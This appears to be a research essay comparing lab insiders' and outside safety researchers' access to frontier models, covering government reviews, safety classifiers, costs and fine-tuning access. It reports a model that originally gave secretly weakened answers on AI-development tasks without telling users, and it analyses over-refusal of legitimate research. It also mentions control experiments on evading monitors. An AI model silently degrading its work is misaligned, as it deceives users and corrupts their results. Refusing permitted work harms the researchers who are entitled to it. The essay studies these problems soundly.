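| 13 days (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 1.02x | 1.05x | 1.08x |
| 30 days (the June order) | 1.06x | 1.12x | 1.19x |
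| 60 days (maximum in a November bill) | 1.12x | 1.26x | 1.41x |
| 90 days (the rejected May draft) | 1.19x | 1.41x | 1.67x |

By itself, a 30-day review creates a gap within Nardo's 1.2x threshold in every column, but it multiplies any existing gap. If uplift doubles every four months and outsiders would have waited a month anyway, the review raises the gap from 1.19x to 1.41x. The review adds nothing to the gap if the company would have spent those 30 days on its own safety tests, so a developer that hands over its model early can spare customers most of the delay.

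Officials will probably want to review more models as cyber abilities improve. On 1 December the UK institute announced that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had both broken into its hardest simulated company network. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the newer model's first success took just over five hours. The network had no human defenders, and a configuration error made it easier to attack. Even so, the order identifies covered models by their cyber abilities, and general-purpose models this capable seem likely to qualify. Outside researchers would then have to wait for a review of a model's hacking abilities even if they wanted to use it for something else, such as writing monitoring software.

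Congress may make the voluntary review compulsory. The American AI Security Act, which Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would require developers to give the NSA covered models before release. The NSA would have 30 days to review each model and could take 30 more. A developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deployment, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. The bill would not limit how long a developer could take to make the recommended changes.

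## Do the safeguards on released models block safety research?

An outside researcher who has waited months for a model may find that it refuses some of her work. Nardo guessed that safeguards would add little to the access gap. So far that looks right for most research but too optimistic for some technical safety work, where safeguards block outsiders but probably not insiders.

### How a classifier handles a request

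Claude Fable 5 has several classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests and replies for restricted topics. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), staff build a classifier by writing rules that separate permitted from blocked content, preparing training examples based on those rules, and training the classifier on them. When a request falls into a blocked area, Fable 5 doesn't answer it. In Anthropic's apps, a less capable model, such as Opus 4.8 or Opus 5, answers instead, and the user sees a notice about the switch. A program that uses the API gets only a refusal with a reason, unless its developer has set up a replacement model.

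Anthropic deliberately accepts some false positives, which are blocks on requests that the rules should allow. Because people can disguise a dangerous task as ordinary research, Anthropic gives its classifiers a safety margin, so they also block requests that resemble dangerous ones but are very likely harmless.

Even an accurate classifier makes many mistakes when harmful requests are rare. Suppose 100 requests in a million are harmful, and a classifier catches 99 of them but also blocks one in every thousand harmless requests. It will block about 1,000 harmless requests, so roughly ten of every eleven blocks will be mistakes. Long tasks are more likely to be interrupted, because an AI agent may send hundreds of requests for one job. If each request has a 0.1% chance of being blocked by mistake, independent of the others, a job of 50 requests has a 5% chance of at least one mistaken block,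 and a job of 1,000 requests has a 63% chance.

Safety research causes more false positives than ordinary work because it deals with the things classifiers look for. To test whether one AI model can catch another slipping a flaw into a program, a researcher needs a model that will write the flaw. This is a normal experiment in AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they try to cause harm, but the request looks like sabotage. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* also explains that the checks cover everything the model reads, including files and web search results. Someone who asks Fable 5 to tidy a folder of recorded attacks could therefore trigger a block without asking anything about hacking.

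Blocks also distort measurements of the model itself. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 fell from second place with 93.18% accuracy to 94th place with 55.56%. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself, and Opus 4.8 passed 17.6% of those the safeguards diverted to it, for an overall rate of 22.0%. If the overall rate is a simple average across tasks, the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks.

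### The same model with different safeguards

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that Project Glasswing partners would get Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards, while selected biologists would get a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones. Being vetted for one field therefore doesn't give a researcher access to the model without any safeguards.

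The launch announcement listed three restricted areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. It said the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. The system card described a fourth restriction, on work that could speed up the development of frontier language models. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that, under this restriction, the model would originally give a deliberately weakened answer without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

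Researchers and developers objected within hours, and Anthropic apologised and made the restriction visible. Safety researchers had particular reason to object. A refusal slows them down, but a secretly weakened answer could lead them to wrongly report that a model lacks an ability, or to trust bad code. One participant in the discussion of Nardo's post had stopped using Fable 5 for some work for fear of silent sabotage.

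Anthropic said it imposed the restriction because Claude might help other developers build equally dangerous systems without equally good safeguards. A participant in the same discussion thought the restriction had more to do with competition than safety. Both motives may have played a part. Anthropic notes in the system card that its terms already forbid customers to use Claude to develop competing models, and it calls the measures "competitive use safeguards" in one of the card's headings.

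Jeremy Howard, head of the nonprofit research group Fast AI, complained that Anthropic was letting itself use its top model for frontier AI research while hindering everyone else. That is an access gap in Nardo's sense. According to the system card, staff used Mythos 5 before release to translate prompts for safety evaluations and build an evaluation pipeline, among other things. Fable 5 might have done both jobs for an outsider, but an outsider couldn't be sure in advance.

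A commentator on LessWrong took a more favourable view in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, arguing that Anthropic would not have released the model without the safeguards. Users' realistic alternative, he argued, was therefore to use Opus all of the time, rather than 5% of the time as a fallback. This is a good defence of the release, but it doesn't show that the access gap is small, because the gap depends on what insiders have, and they had Mythos 5.

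### Nardo's forecast and the replies

In *Model access for third-parties*, Nardo gave three reasons for expecting safeguards to cause little trouble. No outside safety researchers seemed to be complaining about refusals. Insiders might face restrictions too, since companies worry about disloyal employees and misaligned AI. And identity checks could let trusted outsiders past the safeguards. But Nardo said safeguards might still become one of the biggest obstacles to outsiders' work within 6 to 12 months.

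The complaints came in the replies. The page shows no names, but some participants described their work. One said cybersecurity safeguards had been "a huge issue" for their team's control research, including on Opus 4.8, and that Fable 5 refused a broader range of their work. Fable 5 hands blocked cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, so the fallback may not help such a team. A strategy researcher at Forethought, which studies how to make the long-run future go better, reported fairly frequent blocks during about five days of reviewing documents and thinking through arguments with the model.

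Some of the blocks were puzzling. Two people were switched back to Opus, or blocked outright, when they asked about a Forethought argument that the human brain is "undertrained" by the standards of AI models. Another participant was blocked in a similar conversation when Fable 5 began to write about spiking neural networks, which imitate biological neurons. The participant suspected that the biology classifier had caused the block. The same subject caused no block in Claude Code or through the API.

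One researcher wrote that Fable 5 refused anything involving pretraining, even on toy models. When asked for examples, the researcher found fewer than they had remembered. The blocked messages asked for routine help with a coding project and came at the end of a long conversation with Opus, so earlier text may have triggered the classifier. Another user, who started fresh conversations and kept the wording neutral, put about two million tokens of similar work through Fable 5 without any blocks, including experiments on an unusual model design.

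These reports come from a handful of people in Fable 5's first weeks, and people who have had trouble are more likely to write about it. None of them measured what share of their requests was blocked. The replies refute Nardo's impression that nobody was complaining, but they can't show how often safety research gets blocked. Anthropic has also changed some of the classifiers since then.

### Evaluators need versions that don't refuse

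A participant who works on evaluation methods at METR wrote that always being subject to Fable 5's safeguards would be "pretty bad" for measuring AI research ability. If a model fails a task because a classifier intervened, the evaluator learns little about what the company's staff could do with the model.

OpenAI avoided this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol by giving METR the "railfree" version. METR concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. Safeguards that blocked AI research tasks would have made that conclusion much harder to defend. But the railfree version was not enough to answer another of METR's questions, whether future models might learn to evade OpenAI's monitoring. METR said this was impossible to check without deep access to the company's internal systems.

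Apollo had to work with Fable 5's AI research classifiers in place, but other groups' access is harder to establish. One participant suggested that evaluators might keep special access quiet to avoid attracting hackers, or to keep everyone else from asking the developer for it too. Others thought that evaluators should be free to say whether they had it. Some groups may therefore have exemptions that the rest of the field doesn't know about.

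### How much blocked work would matter?

The effect on research speed depends on how much work the safeguards divert and how much worse the fallback model is. Suppose the stronger model does a job r times as fast as the fallback, and the safeguards send a share b of an outsider's work to the fallback. Insiders use the stronger model for everything. Then:

uplift gap = (1 − b) + b × r

Here b is measured by how long the work takes an insider.

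| Share of work diverted | Stronger model 1.3 times as fast | 2 times as fast | 5 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.02x | 1.05x | 1.2x |
| 20% | 1.06x | 1.2x | 1.8x |
| 60% | 1.18x | 1.6x | 3.4x |

If Fable 5 is only somewhat better than Opus, even a researcher who has 60% of her work diverted to the fallback stays within Nardo's threshold of 1.2x. Nardo's forecast is therefore defensible for 2026 even if some of the complaints are typical. The forecast gets weaker if the next models are much better than their fallbacks, because diverting 5% of the work is then enough to reach the threshold. The formula also assumes that the fallback will do the work, but the control team that had trouble with Opus 4.8 might have had to do some of its work with no model, or with one from another company.

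### What the companies have changed

Anthropic has reduced the number of blocks in two areas. In August it retrained the biology classifier, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. The change mostly helped people with everyday health and study questions, and requests about professional biology research still go to Opus. It may also have reduced the odd blocks on discussions of brains, if the biology classifier caused them.

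Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, published on 1 September, says Claude Code users can expect the cybersecurity safeguards to intervene about 60% less often per session. One reason is that Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for software vulnerabilities, but not to write code that exploits them. Requests for penetration testing, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, still go to Opus. A control researcher should therefore find it easier to get a model to look for planted flaws than to get it to attack the test environment.

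According to the new model's system card, Anthropic widened the safety margin because Fable 5.1 is better at hacking, and the classifiers will continue to block some harmless uses. The number of blocks could still fall because Anthropic removed a common activity from the restricted list. Anthropic may widen the margin again the next time a model gets better at hacking.

Less is known about the restriction on AI development. According to Anthropic's current help article, it covers a "narrow set" of tasks, such as infrastructure for training across many machines and AI chip design. The June system card also mentioned pretraining pipelines. Both lists only give examples, so the difference doesn't prove that Anthropic has relaxed the rule.

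The company says that as of September its false-positive rates were lowest for biology, distillation and AI development. It charges customers for requests blocked in those three categories, even if they are blocked before any output, to discourage coordinated attacks on the safeguards. A researcher whose harmless request is blocked in one of these categories therefore pays for both the refusal and the answer from Opus.

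Anthropic's figures don't show what share of blocks are mistakes or how often safety researchers are blocked. The launch figure of under 5% counts sessions with any block, justified or not. The 0.03% estimate covers all traffic under the abandoned secret version of the restriction. A group that trains small models every day could hit the restriction hundreds of times as often as the average customer without changing either number much.

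OpenAI publishes even less about mistaken blocks. In a test of attempts to get forbidden hacking help, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That measures how well the safeguards stop misuse, not how often they block harmless requests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* claims Astra is also better than Sol at avoiding unnecessary refusals, but OpenAI warned before the launch that the safeguards would cause more friction than it ultimately wanted. They may interrupt agents that run for a long time, or work that doesn't appear related to cybersecurity. Users of ChatGPT and Codex may be able to review a paused action and continue, but in the API, which many automated experiments use, the task stops. Fortune notes that Hugging Face had already run into refusals of legitimate security work.

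OpenAI has not announced a block on AI research like Anthropic's. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says the company matched its safeguards to each model's abilities and rated the GPT-5.6 models "High" for cybersecurity and biology but not for self-improvement. GPT-6.2 Astra has since received a "High" rating for self-improvement, which could give OpenAI a reason to add restrictions. For now, a researcher whose work Fable 5 blocks may be able to do it with an OpenAI model.

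### Who can get the blocks lifted?

Companies usually deal with false positives by checking who the customer is, which banks call "know your customer", and then relaxing the safeguards. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber began as a pilot and later grew to include GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 fine-tuned for defensive work. VPNCentral's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations* describes tiers in which verified defenders get more capable tools under closer oversight.

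Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program gives approved applicants certain Opus and Sonnet models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards, and the company said in September that Mythos models would follow. A matching Life Sciences Verification Program relaxes only the biology safeguards and has enrolled its first participants, in partnership with the US government.

Some control researchers might qualify for the cybersecurity programme, if Anthropic accepts that planting and catching flaws in code is defensive work. But approval wouldn't help with a block on AI development, and neither company appears to have announced a programme that would. In its help article, Anthropic says it plans to consider further access for cyber defence and biology, but doesn't mention AI safety.

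The difference is partly commercial. Security companies and drug developers buy a lot of AI, so false positives threaten sales. If the AI development classifier affects only a tiny share of traffic, few customers are asking for an exemption from it.

The kind of risk may also matter. An identity check can establish that an applicant works for a hospital's security team and is unlikely to be a criminal. But Anthropic worries that AI development work will help other developers, and an honest safety group could help them by publishing a better training method. A ten-person nonprofit doesn't have the enormous number of chips needed to build a frontier model, though, so Anthropic could exempt it with little risk of creating a competitor. The terms could still forbid the group to share what it learned with competitors.

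Anthropic has made similar exceptions before. In *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*, it says it has given selected safety researchers special access to Claude since 2022, before Claude was on sale. In another document, it describes letting some users bypass its classifiers after staff examined their organisation, security and compliance with its policies. It also gave government testers model versions that ranged from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded, according to its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*.

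METR has the largest recent exception to the default. According to a Reuters story carried by CNA, since October six METR employees have had roughly the same access to Anthropic's internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. SecureBio has a much narrower exception and needs approval to publish. Researchers elsewhere can't apply for the same terms.

### Usage terms and account bans

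Developers can also close the accounts of people who break their rules, and safety researchers sometimes have to break them, because testing safeguards requires trying to get forbidden answers. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued that the fear of bans and lawsuits discouraged such research. They asked companies to promise not to sue over good-faith safety research that follows accepted rules for disclosing flaws (a legal safe harbour) and not to close the accounts of researchers who do it (a technical safe harbour). They considered the companies' own researcher access programmes an inadequate substitute, partly because the companies choose who gets in.

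Anthropic now invites some of this work. Its *Voluntary commitments* lists a disclosure policy for security flaws, an address for reporting ways around the safeguards, and bounties for finding holes in the classifiers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports that the company added a programme for cybersecurity bypasses of Fable 5 when the model returned from suspension. These schemes suit researchers who attack the safeguards, but someone who studies deception or flattery has no bypass to report, even though they may need equally strange prompts.

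Account monitoring has also become more elaborate. OpenAI applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers higher-risk and looks for misuse across a user's separate conversations. It doesn't say how it rates accounts. A researcher who spends a month collecting prompts that make models misbehave could plausibly be rated higher-risk, and would then be testing a model that refuses more often than it does for other customers.

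Measures against distillation can also interfere with research. Since 1 September, new Anthropic API accounts have been unable to edit Claude's earlier replies in a conversation while keeping the record of its earlier thinking. Anthropic did this because people copying the model used such edits to extract that thinking. Safety researchers can use the same technique to test how a model behaves when the conversation shows it saying something it didn't say. Existing accounts can still make these edits with current models, so the change affects newly founded groups first. The restriction will apply to everyone on future models.

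## Can outsiders afford to use models as heavily as lab staff do?

Outside researchers who have access to a model may still be unable to afford heavy use of it. When an Anthropic employee starts fifty agents, they run on chips the company already owns or rents, so Anthropic mainly gives up whatever else those chips could have been doing. An outsider who starts fifty agents on the same model pays the list price for every token, which includes the developer's profit, and her account can process only a limited number of tokens per minute.

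If list prices include the 70% compute margin that Bloomberg reported for OpenAI, that margin alone means the developer can get more than three times as much work out of a model as a customer who spends the same amount.

### Cheap answers and expensive records

The price of a fixed level of AI ability is falling, but running the newest model on the hardest work it can do is getting more expensive. People who disagree about whether AI is getting cheaper are usually talking about different costs.

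The median list price fell from about $30 per million tokens in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026, according to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026). But the best models cost far more than the median, and a model that thinks for longer uses more tokens on the same question.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, therefore measured the cost of a whole test. They took each model's token count from Epoch AI, a research nonprofit that tracks AI progress, and multiplied it by the lowest price any provider charged at the time. The prices came from copies of a comparison site archived between April 2024 and November 2025. Their main estimates leave out any model that cost more and scored lower than an earlier one, since a sensible buyer would not choose it.

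The cost of reaching a given score fell about 5-fold a year on graduate-level science questions and about 12-fold on competition mathematics. The estimate for software engineering was also about 5-fold, but it rests on 13 data points and is compatible with no fall. But the cost of running whichever model held the record rose 3- to 18-fold a year over the same period. Gundlach and colleagues explain that both can happen at once. If computing gets 10 times cheaper but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much of it, the new record costs 10 times as much as the old one. They warn that access to the best models may concentrate among users with large budgets.

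The rising trend rests on less data than the falling one because few models ever hold a record. The frontier sample for the science test had only seven entries. Costs can also fall at the frontier, as OpenAI claims they did with GPT-6.2 Astra. But there is reason to expect hard tasks to stay expensive. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* notes that reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards success, makes new tasks possible largely by teaching models to use longer outputs well, and that harder tasks often need more steps anyway.

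Estimates of how fast prices are falling vary widely. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) find that the lowest price of reaching a given test score falls 13-fold each year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on the science test for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question.

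*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds a much slower fall in prices. Its index tracks list prices across the market, adjusted for ability, instead of the price of the cheapest model at each level. The index fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with no fall in the last seven months. The average price of the models on sale rose slightly, so buyers gained only because new models were better than the ones they replaced.

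Zhu could not establish that the price of a completed task had fallen. Two of his three versions of the index rose and one fell, and the uncertainty range for each included no change. He also withdrew a per-task result from an earlier version of the paper. These findings don't refute the 13-fold figure, because his data were limited. He had only one measurement of each model's token use, from the summer of 2026, which he applied to earlier months, and his data covered 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest prices in the Epoch AI data.

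A researcher with a fixed, checkable job, such as labelling a million chat transcripts, can switch to whichever model does it most cheaply, so the 13-fold figure is closer to her experience. Someone who needs the newest model for open-ended work is in a position closer to Zhu's. One reader of Roodman and Bye's post expected the total cost of real work to fall much more slowly than the cost of test answers, because real work also involves retries, checks and a person who approves the result.

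### A small budget as a long delay

An outsider who can't afford a new model's abilities can wait until they get cheaper. Suppose she can pay only a tenth of what an insider's use would cost. According to Roodman and Bye, the price of a new level of performance falls by 66% in a quarter at first, so she could afford it after about six months. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price falls 5-fold to 10-fold a year, which would mean a wait of 12 to 17 months. Either wait is longer than the three and a half months it took for a model comparable to Mythos Preview to go on general sale.

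That comparison overstates the problem for a researcher who can divide up her work. She can use the newest model for the tenth of the project that needs it most and a cheaper one for the rest. If the cheaper model is nearly as good at the rest, she loses little.

Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI control, gives another reason for optimism. It attributes the rise in cost per task to models taking on longer tasks. For the longest tasks that frontier models can complete half the time, it estimates that using a model costs roughly 3% of what a person would. By that measure, a nonprofit that can pay a researcher to do a job can easily pay a model to try it. However, at that price a lab may run the same task thirty times with small variations, and an outsider who runs it only once will learn less.

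AI researcher Daniel Paleka put the pessimistic view in the title of a November 2025 post, *You are going to get priced out of the best AI coding tools*. Nardo cites the post in *Model access for third-parties* to support a forecast that frontier models will get more expensive. Nardo expects this because larger models and longer thinking will use more chips, and each chip will have more valuable alternative uses.

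So far the evidence for Paleka's prediction is mixed. In April 2026 LeadDev, a publication for software engineers, reported that heavy coding work with Claude now frequently required paying API rates on top of a subscription. Eduardo Ariño de la Rubia of the Central European University told LeadDev that the tools now used far more tokens, so companies were not simply raising prices. OpenAI's 20% price cut in November is evidence against the prediction, although a customer whose agents now use twice as many tokens still pays 60% more.

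### What would heavy use cost?

Anthropic has roughly 30,000 agents running at once on one internal platform. If the company employs about 5,000 people, that is an average of six per person, although some teams surely run hundreds and others none. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year, and growing about fourfold annually.

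To see what an outsider would pay for something similar, take GPT-6.2 Astra's list price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Assume that an agent reads 20 million tokens a day and writes 1 million. Agents read far more than they write because they go back over files and their own earlier steps. Each agent then costs:

20 × $8 + 1 × $40 = $200 a day, or $73,000 a year

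Developers often charge less for cached input, which is input the model has recently processed. The table's third column assumes that 90% of the input is cached and costs a tenth of the normal price. The fourth removes a 70% margin from the list price, as a rough guess at what the same use costs the developer.

| Agents running all year | List price | With cached input | Without markup |
|---|---|---|---|
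| 10 | $730,000 | $257,000 | $219,000 |
| 100 | $7.3 million | $2.6 million | $2.2 million |
| 1,000 | $73 million | $26 million | $22 million |

Epoch AI, one of the better-known outside organisations, reported raising over ten million dollars in 2025 (Epoch AI, 2026). Ten agents at list price would cost about 7% of that, which a group of its size could afford. A hundred would cost almost three quarters, leaving little for salaries, and a thousand would cost seven times that amount. Even the UK AI Security Institute, with a budget of roughly $80 million a year, would have to spend about nine tenths of it on a thousand agents.

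The daily token use is an assumption, and halving it would halve every figure, but it is not high by Anthropic's standards. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a safety experiment from April 2026 in which nine Claude agents worked for a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing. That works out to $22.50 per agent-hour, or $540 a day for an agent running around the clock, more than twice the $200 in the example. Some of that money may have paid for the agents' experiments rather than their tokens.

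The agents in the experiment proposed hypotheses, ran tests, shared their findings and closed 97% of the performance gap they were assigned, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week. The agents had a score they could try to raise, so the result is weak evidence about projects in which success is hard to measure. An established nonprofit can manage $18,000 for one project, but it would have difficulty keeping up with a lab that can run such a project every day.

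The access gap depends on how fast each person works, so a small group doesn't need thousands of agents to keep up. At Anthropic's apparent average of six agents per employee, a ten-person nonprofit would need sixty. These would cost about $4.4 million a year, or $438,000 per researcher, which is probably more than most of them earn.

Running one agent instead of six puts an outsider at the greatest disadvantage in software work. Six agents can search for ways past a monitor almost six times as fast as one, because each can try different attacks, but the extra agents add little to conceptual or policy research that has to wait for human judgement.

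Not every nonprofit would want to spend that much at present, either. In November Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own real work, and none met the standard it sets for employees. A group like Epoch would lose out by replacing half its staff with agents, even if the agents cost the same as the staff. As models improve, agents become better value, and groups that can't afford them are at a greater disadvantage.

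### Money can't always buy more use

The thousand agents in the example would process 21 billion tokens a day, or nearly 15 million a minute. If a rate limit held the account to 2 million a minute, only about 137 agents could run at full speed, whatever the owner could pay. Developers usually raise the limits of large, established customers, so a bank with a long contract can get a higher limit more easily than a new nonprofit that wants to run one huge experiment.

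Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that outside researchers who test models before release often have to share a single rate-limited connection. They quickly reach the cap and can't finish large or thorough evaluations in the time they have, which some said had shrunk from weeks to days. They also find it increasingly expensive to build tests that measure models' security skills properly, because larger tests use more computing. A bigger grant would cover that expense, but it wouldn't raise the rate limit or give them more time.

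Cost is also a problem for academic groups. Gundlach and colleagues found that running a standard software engineering test on some models costs thousands of dollars. A study that runs the test five times on each of ten models costs fifty times as much as a single run. They argue that such costs have shifted independent testing from universities to private companies, which can afford it but publish only some of their data.

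### Could philanthropists pay?

Nardo expects prices to rise but is optimistic that outsiders can pay them. *Model access for third-parties* argues that philanthropists will probably be able to spend billions of dollars during the transition to superintelligence, and that AI labour will be one of the best uses of that money. The money should be enough if developers sell outsiders their best internal models without a markup. Funders who expect to spend most of their money on computing can protect themselves against rising prices by investing in chips, data centres or related companies in advance.

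Matching the 30,000 agents on Anthropic's platform would cost about $2.2 billion a year at list price in the example above, or around $660 million without markup. A few very rich donors could pay that. But $2.2 billion is about 200 times what Epoch AI raised in 2025, so Nardo's argument depends on a huge increase in funding for such groups. The money would also have to arrive in time. A foundation that normally takes six months to approve a grant could miss the whole period when insiders' uplift rises from 84x to 1700x in Nardo's scenario.

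The condition about markup matters more, because a developer has no commercial reason to sell at cost to customers who will pay more, or to sell them a model it would otherwise keep to itself. Nardo's optimism therefore applies only if somebody has already persuaded the developers to help. By default, outsiders pay list price, so their money buys about a third as much as it would at cost.

Buying shares in chipmakers in advance would help a foundation if a chip shortage raised the price of tokens. Suppose it sets aside $73 million to run a thousand agents for a year, and the price of tokens then doubles. The money would pay for only 500 agents if it were held in cash, but it would still pay for all thousand if it were in chipmaker shares that had also doubled. The shares might not rise enough if the bill doubled because each task took twice as many tokens. Few foundations would want to put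 most of their money into one industry, although computing would probably also get cheaper if that industry crashed.

Investments of this kind don't protect a funder against rationing. Demand for AI chips continues to exceed supply, according to Epoch AI. A seller that has less than customers want at its price has to decide who goes without, and lowering the price for some customers makes the shortage worse. A developer that sold tokens at cost to safety groups would give up chip time that its own researchers or best customers wanted, so it would have a reason to cap how much the groups could buy. A foundation could get its own chips by owning a data centre, but the developer would still keep its models' weights, so the foundation could run only models that anyone can download.

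Scarcity is a weak excuse for turning away a few small groups, though. A thousand agents would be about 3% of the number on one Anthropic platform. Capacity at the biggest companies is also growing quickly, and Epoch AI estimates that the capacity of the world's chips to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. A developer that wanted to serve safety researchers could find the chips, but nobody is responsible for doing so under the ordinary process of allocating them.

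### Research credits and ordinary discounts

Developers subsidise some outside research, but on a much smaller scale. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) describes Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program, which gives safety and alignment researchers free API credits, usually $1,000 but sometimes more. The standard usage policies apply.

At $200 a day, $1,000 pays for one agent for five days. At the hourly cost of Anthropic's April experiment, it pays for about 44 hours, and repeating the whole experiment would take eighteen such grants. People also use models more heavily now than they did when *AI labs can boost external safety research* gave the same $1,000 figure in July 2024. At that time, a researcher was more likely to send a model a few thousand questions than to leave a team of agents running overnight.

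Some outsiders have had more. The same post reports that Anthropic gave free API access to some people funded by Open Philanthropy, a large donor to AI safety work. In 2024 Anthropic also ran a one-off scheme that paid outside groups to develop tests of advanced capabilities. This can cover a real project's costs, but the developer decides which projects to fund.

Most of this support would probably disappear if nobody cared about outside safety research. Anthropic reserves the credits for safety and alignment work, so they don't count as default access. The scheme to fund new tests is a less clear case, because a developer needs good tests to improve and sell its own models. It might have paid for some of them anyway, though perhaps not the ones most likely to embarrass it.

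The subsidies that would survive are the ones any customer can get. Zhu lists discounts for cached input, batches of work that can wait, committed usage, and enterprise agreements. Safety groups can use the first two as easily as large companies can, and a researcher who can wait overnight for results may save a good deal. The other two favour buyers who can commit to heavy spending over a long period, which nonprofits that depend on annual grants can rarely do.

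## Will outsiders be able to fine-tune frontier models and look inside them?

An ordinary API only takes in text and returns text, so many experiments are impossible even for a safety researcher with unlimited money for tokens. To retrain a model or see how it computes an answer, she needs functions that the developer must build and choose to offer. Since 2023, developers have given a few evaluators access to more of these functions, but have begun to withdraw some of them from ordinary customers.

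### What researchers needed in 2023

In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) sorted access to a language model into five groups: sampling its output, fine-tuning it, inspecting its internals, modifying those internals, and having background material such as training data or snapshots from different stages of training. They classified 66 AI safety papers by the access each one used and interviewed 12 researchers.

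Private firms wrote 37 of the papers, and 26 of those studied only the firm's own models. Academics wrote 18, of which only one relied on in-house access, ten used open-weight models and five used an API. A third of the papers on evaluation used only an API, but none of the papers on alignment (making models honest, helpful and harmless) or interpretability (explaining how they work inside) did. Nearly three quarters of the alignment papers fine-tuned a model.

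Bucknall and Trager started from the publications of five organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and then added papers that cited those publications, so their sample probably overstates how much of the field works on in-house models. Published papers also can't show which projects researchers gave up. In the interviews, seven people, all at academic labs, said that access often determined which projects they took on. One wanted to study how fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour, but couldn't without a practical way to fine-tune it.

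Eight interviewees complained that developers disclosed too little about their models. Bucknall and Trager give the example of an author who attributed a model's odd behaviour to its training on human ratings, and learned after publication that the model had not been trained that way.

Interpretability researchers wanted the most access. One said they would need "everything", including full access to the code. But most of their work in 2023 used small toy models, partly because the techniques were too immature for the largest ones, so closed models limited them less than one might expect. Bucknall and Trager left access to model internals out of the research API they recommended, because the data was sensitive and the methods were young. They asked for output probabilities, fine-tuning, families of related models, more information, and continued access to old versions so that others can repeat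 experiments.

### What developers offer now

| Kind of access | Research that needs it | Public APIs in 2023 | Latest known position | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities | Measuring rare answers; robustness | OpenAI only, up to five tokens | Known examples still date from 2023 | Unclear |
| Fine-tuning | Alignment methods; hidden abilities | OpenAI only, on older models | OpenAI stops new jobs in January 2027 | Wider until 2025, then narrower |
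| Prefilled replies | Seeing how a model continues from words it did not choose | Offered by Anthropic in 2025, if not before | Claude 4.6 and 4.7 models reject it | Narrower |
| Raw chain of thought | Detecting cheating and deception | None: reasoning models came in 2024 | Some evaluators | Wider for evaluators |
| Internal activations | Interpretability; lie detectors | None | A few people with employee-like access | Little change |
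| Training checkpoints | Tracing when a behaviour appears | None | Some evaluators | Wider for evaluators |
| Helpful-only versions | Measuring abilities that refusals hide | None | Some evaluators | Wider for evaluators |

Seeing a model's output probabilities can save researchers a lot of sampling. A language model gives every possible next token a probability and then picks one. Suppose it gives a dangerous one-word answer once in 10,000 tries. A researcher who sees only the text needs about a million replies to estimate that rate with a standard error of 10%. If the API shows the probabilities, she can read the rate off a single reply. This works less well for a model that reasons before it answers, because the probability then depends on the reasoning it produced that time. OpenAI's 2023 API showed at most the five most likely tokens, so it might have left out such a rare answer.

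The history of outside access is clearest for fine-tuning. In August 2023 OpenAI's customers could fine-tune only its base GPT-3 models. The 2024 survey *AI labs can boost external safety research* lists GPT-3.5 and then GPT-4o as available for fine-tuning, and notes that OpenAI had let some academics fine-tune GPT-4. By July 2025 OpenAI also had a public API for fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Providing Deep Model Access to Safety Researchers*. No major developer had offered that two years earlier.

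OpenAI then reversed course and, on 7 May 2026, closed its self-serve fine-tuning to organisations that had never used it. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, customers who had not run a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days lost the ability to create new ones on 2 July 2026, and everyone else will lose it on 6 January 2027. Even before the company announced the closure, outsiders could no longer fine-tune a frontier OpenAI model through the public service. One customer in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* counted only GPT-4.1 variants for ordinary fine-tuning and o4-mini for reinforcement learning, although OpenAI had been selling GPT-5 models since August 2025.

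Existing fine-tuned models will run until OpenAI retires their base models. After that, a researcher who has published results on a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 won't be able to rerun her experiment.

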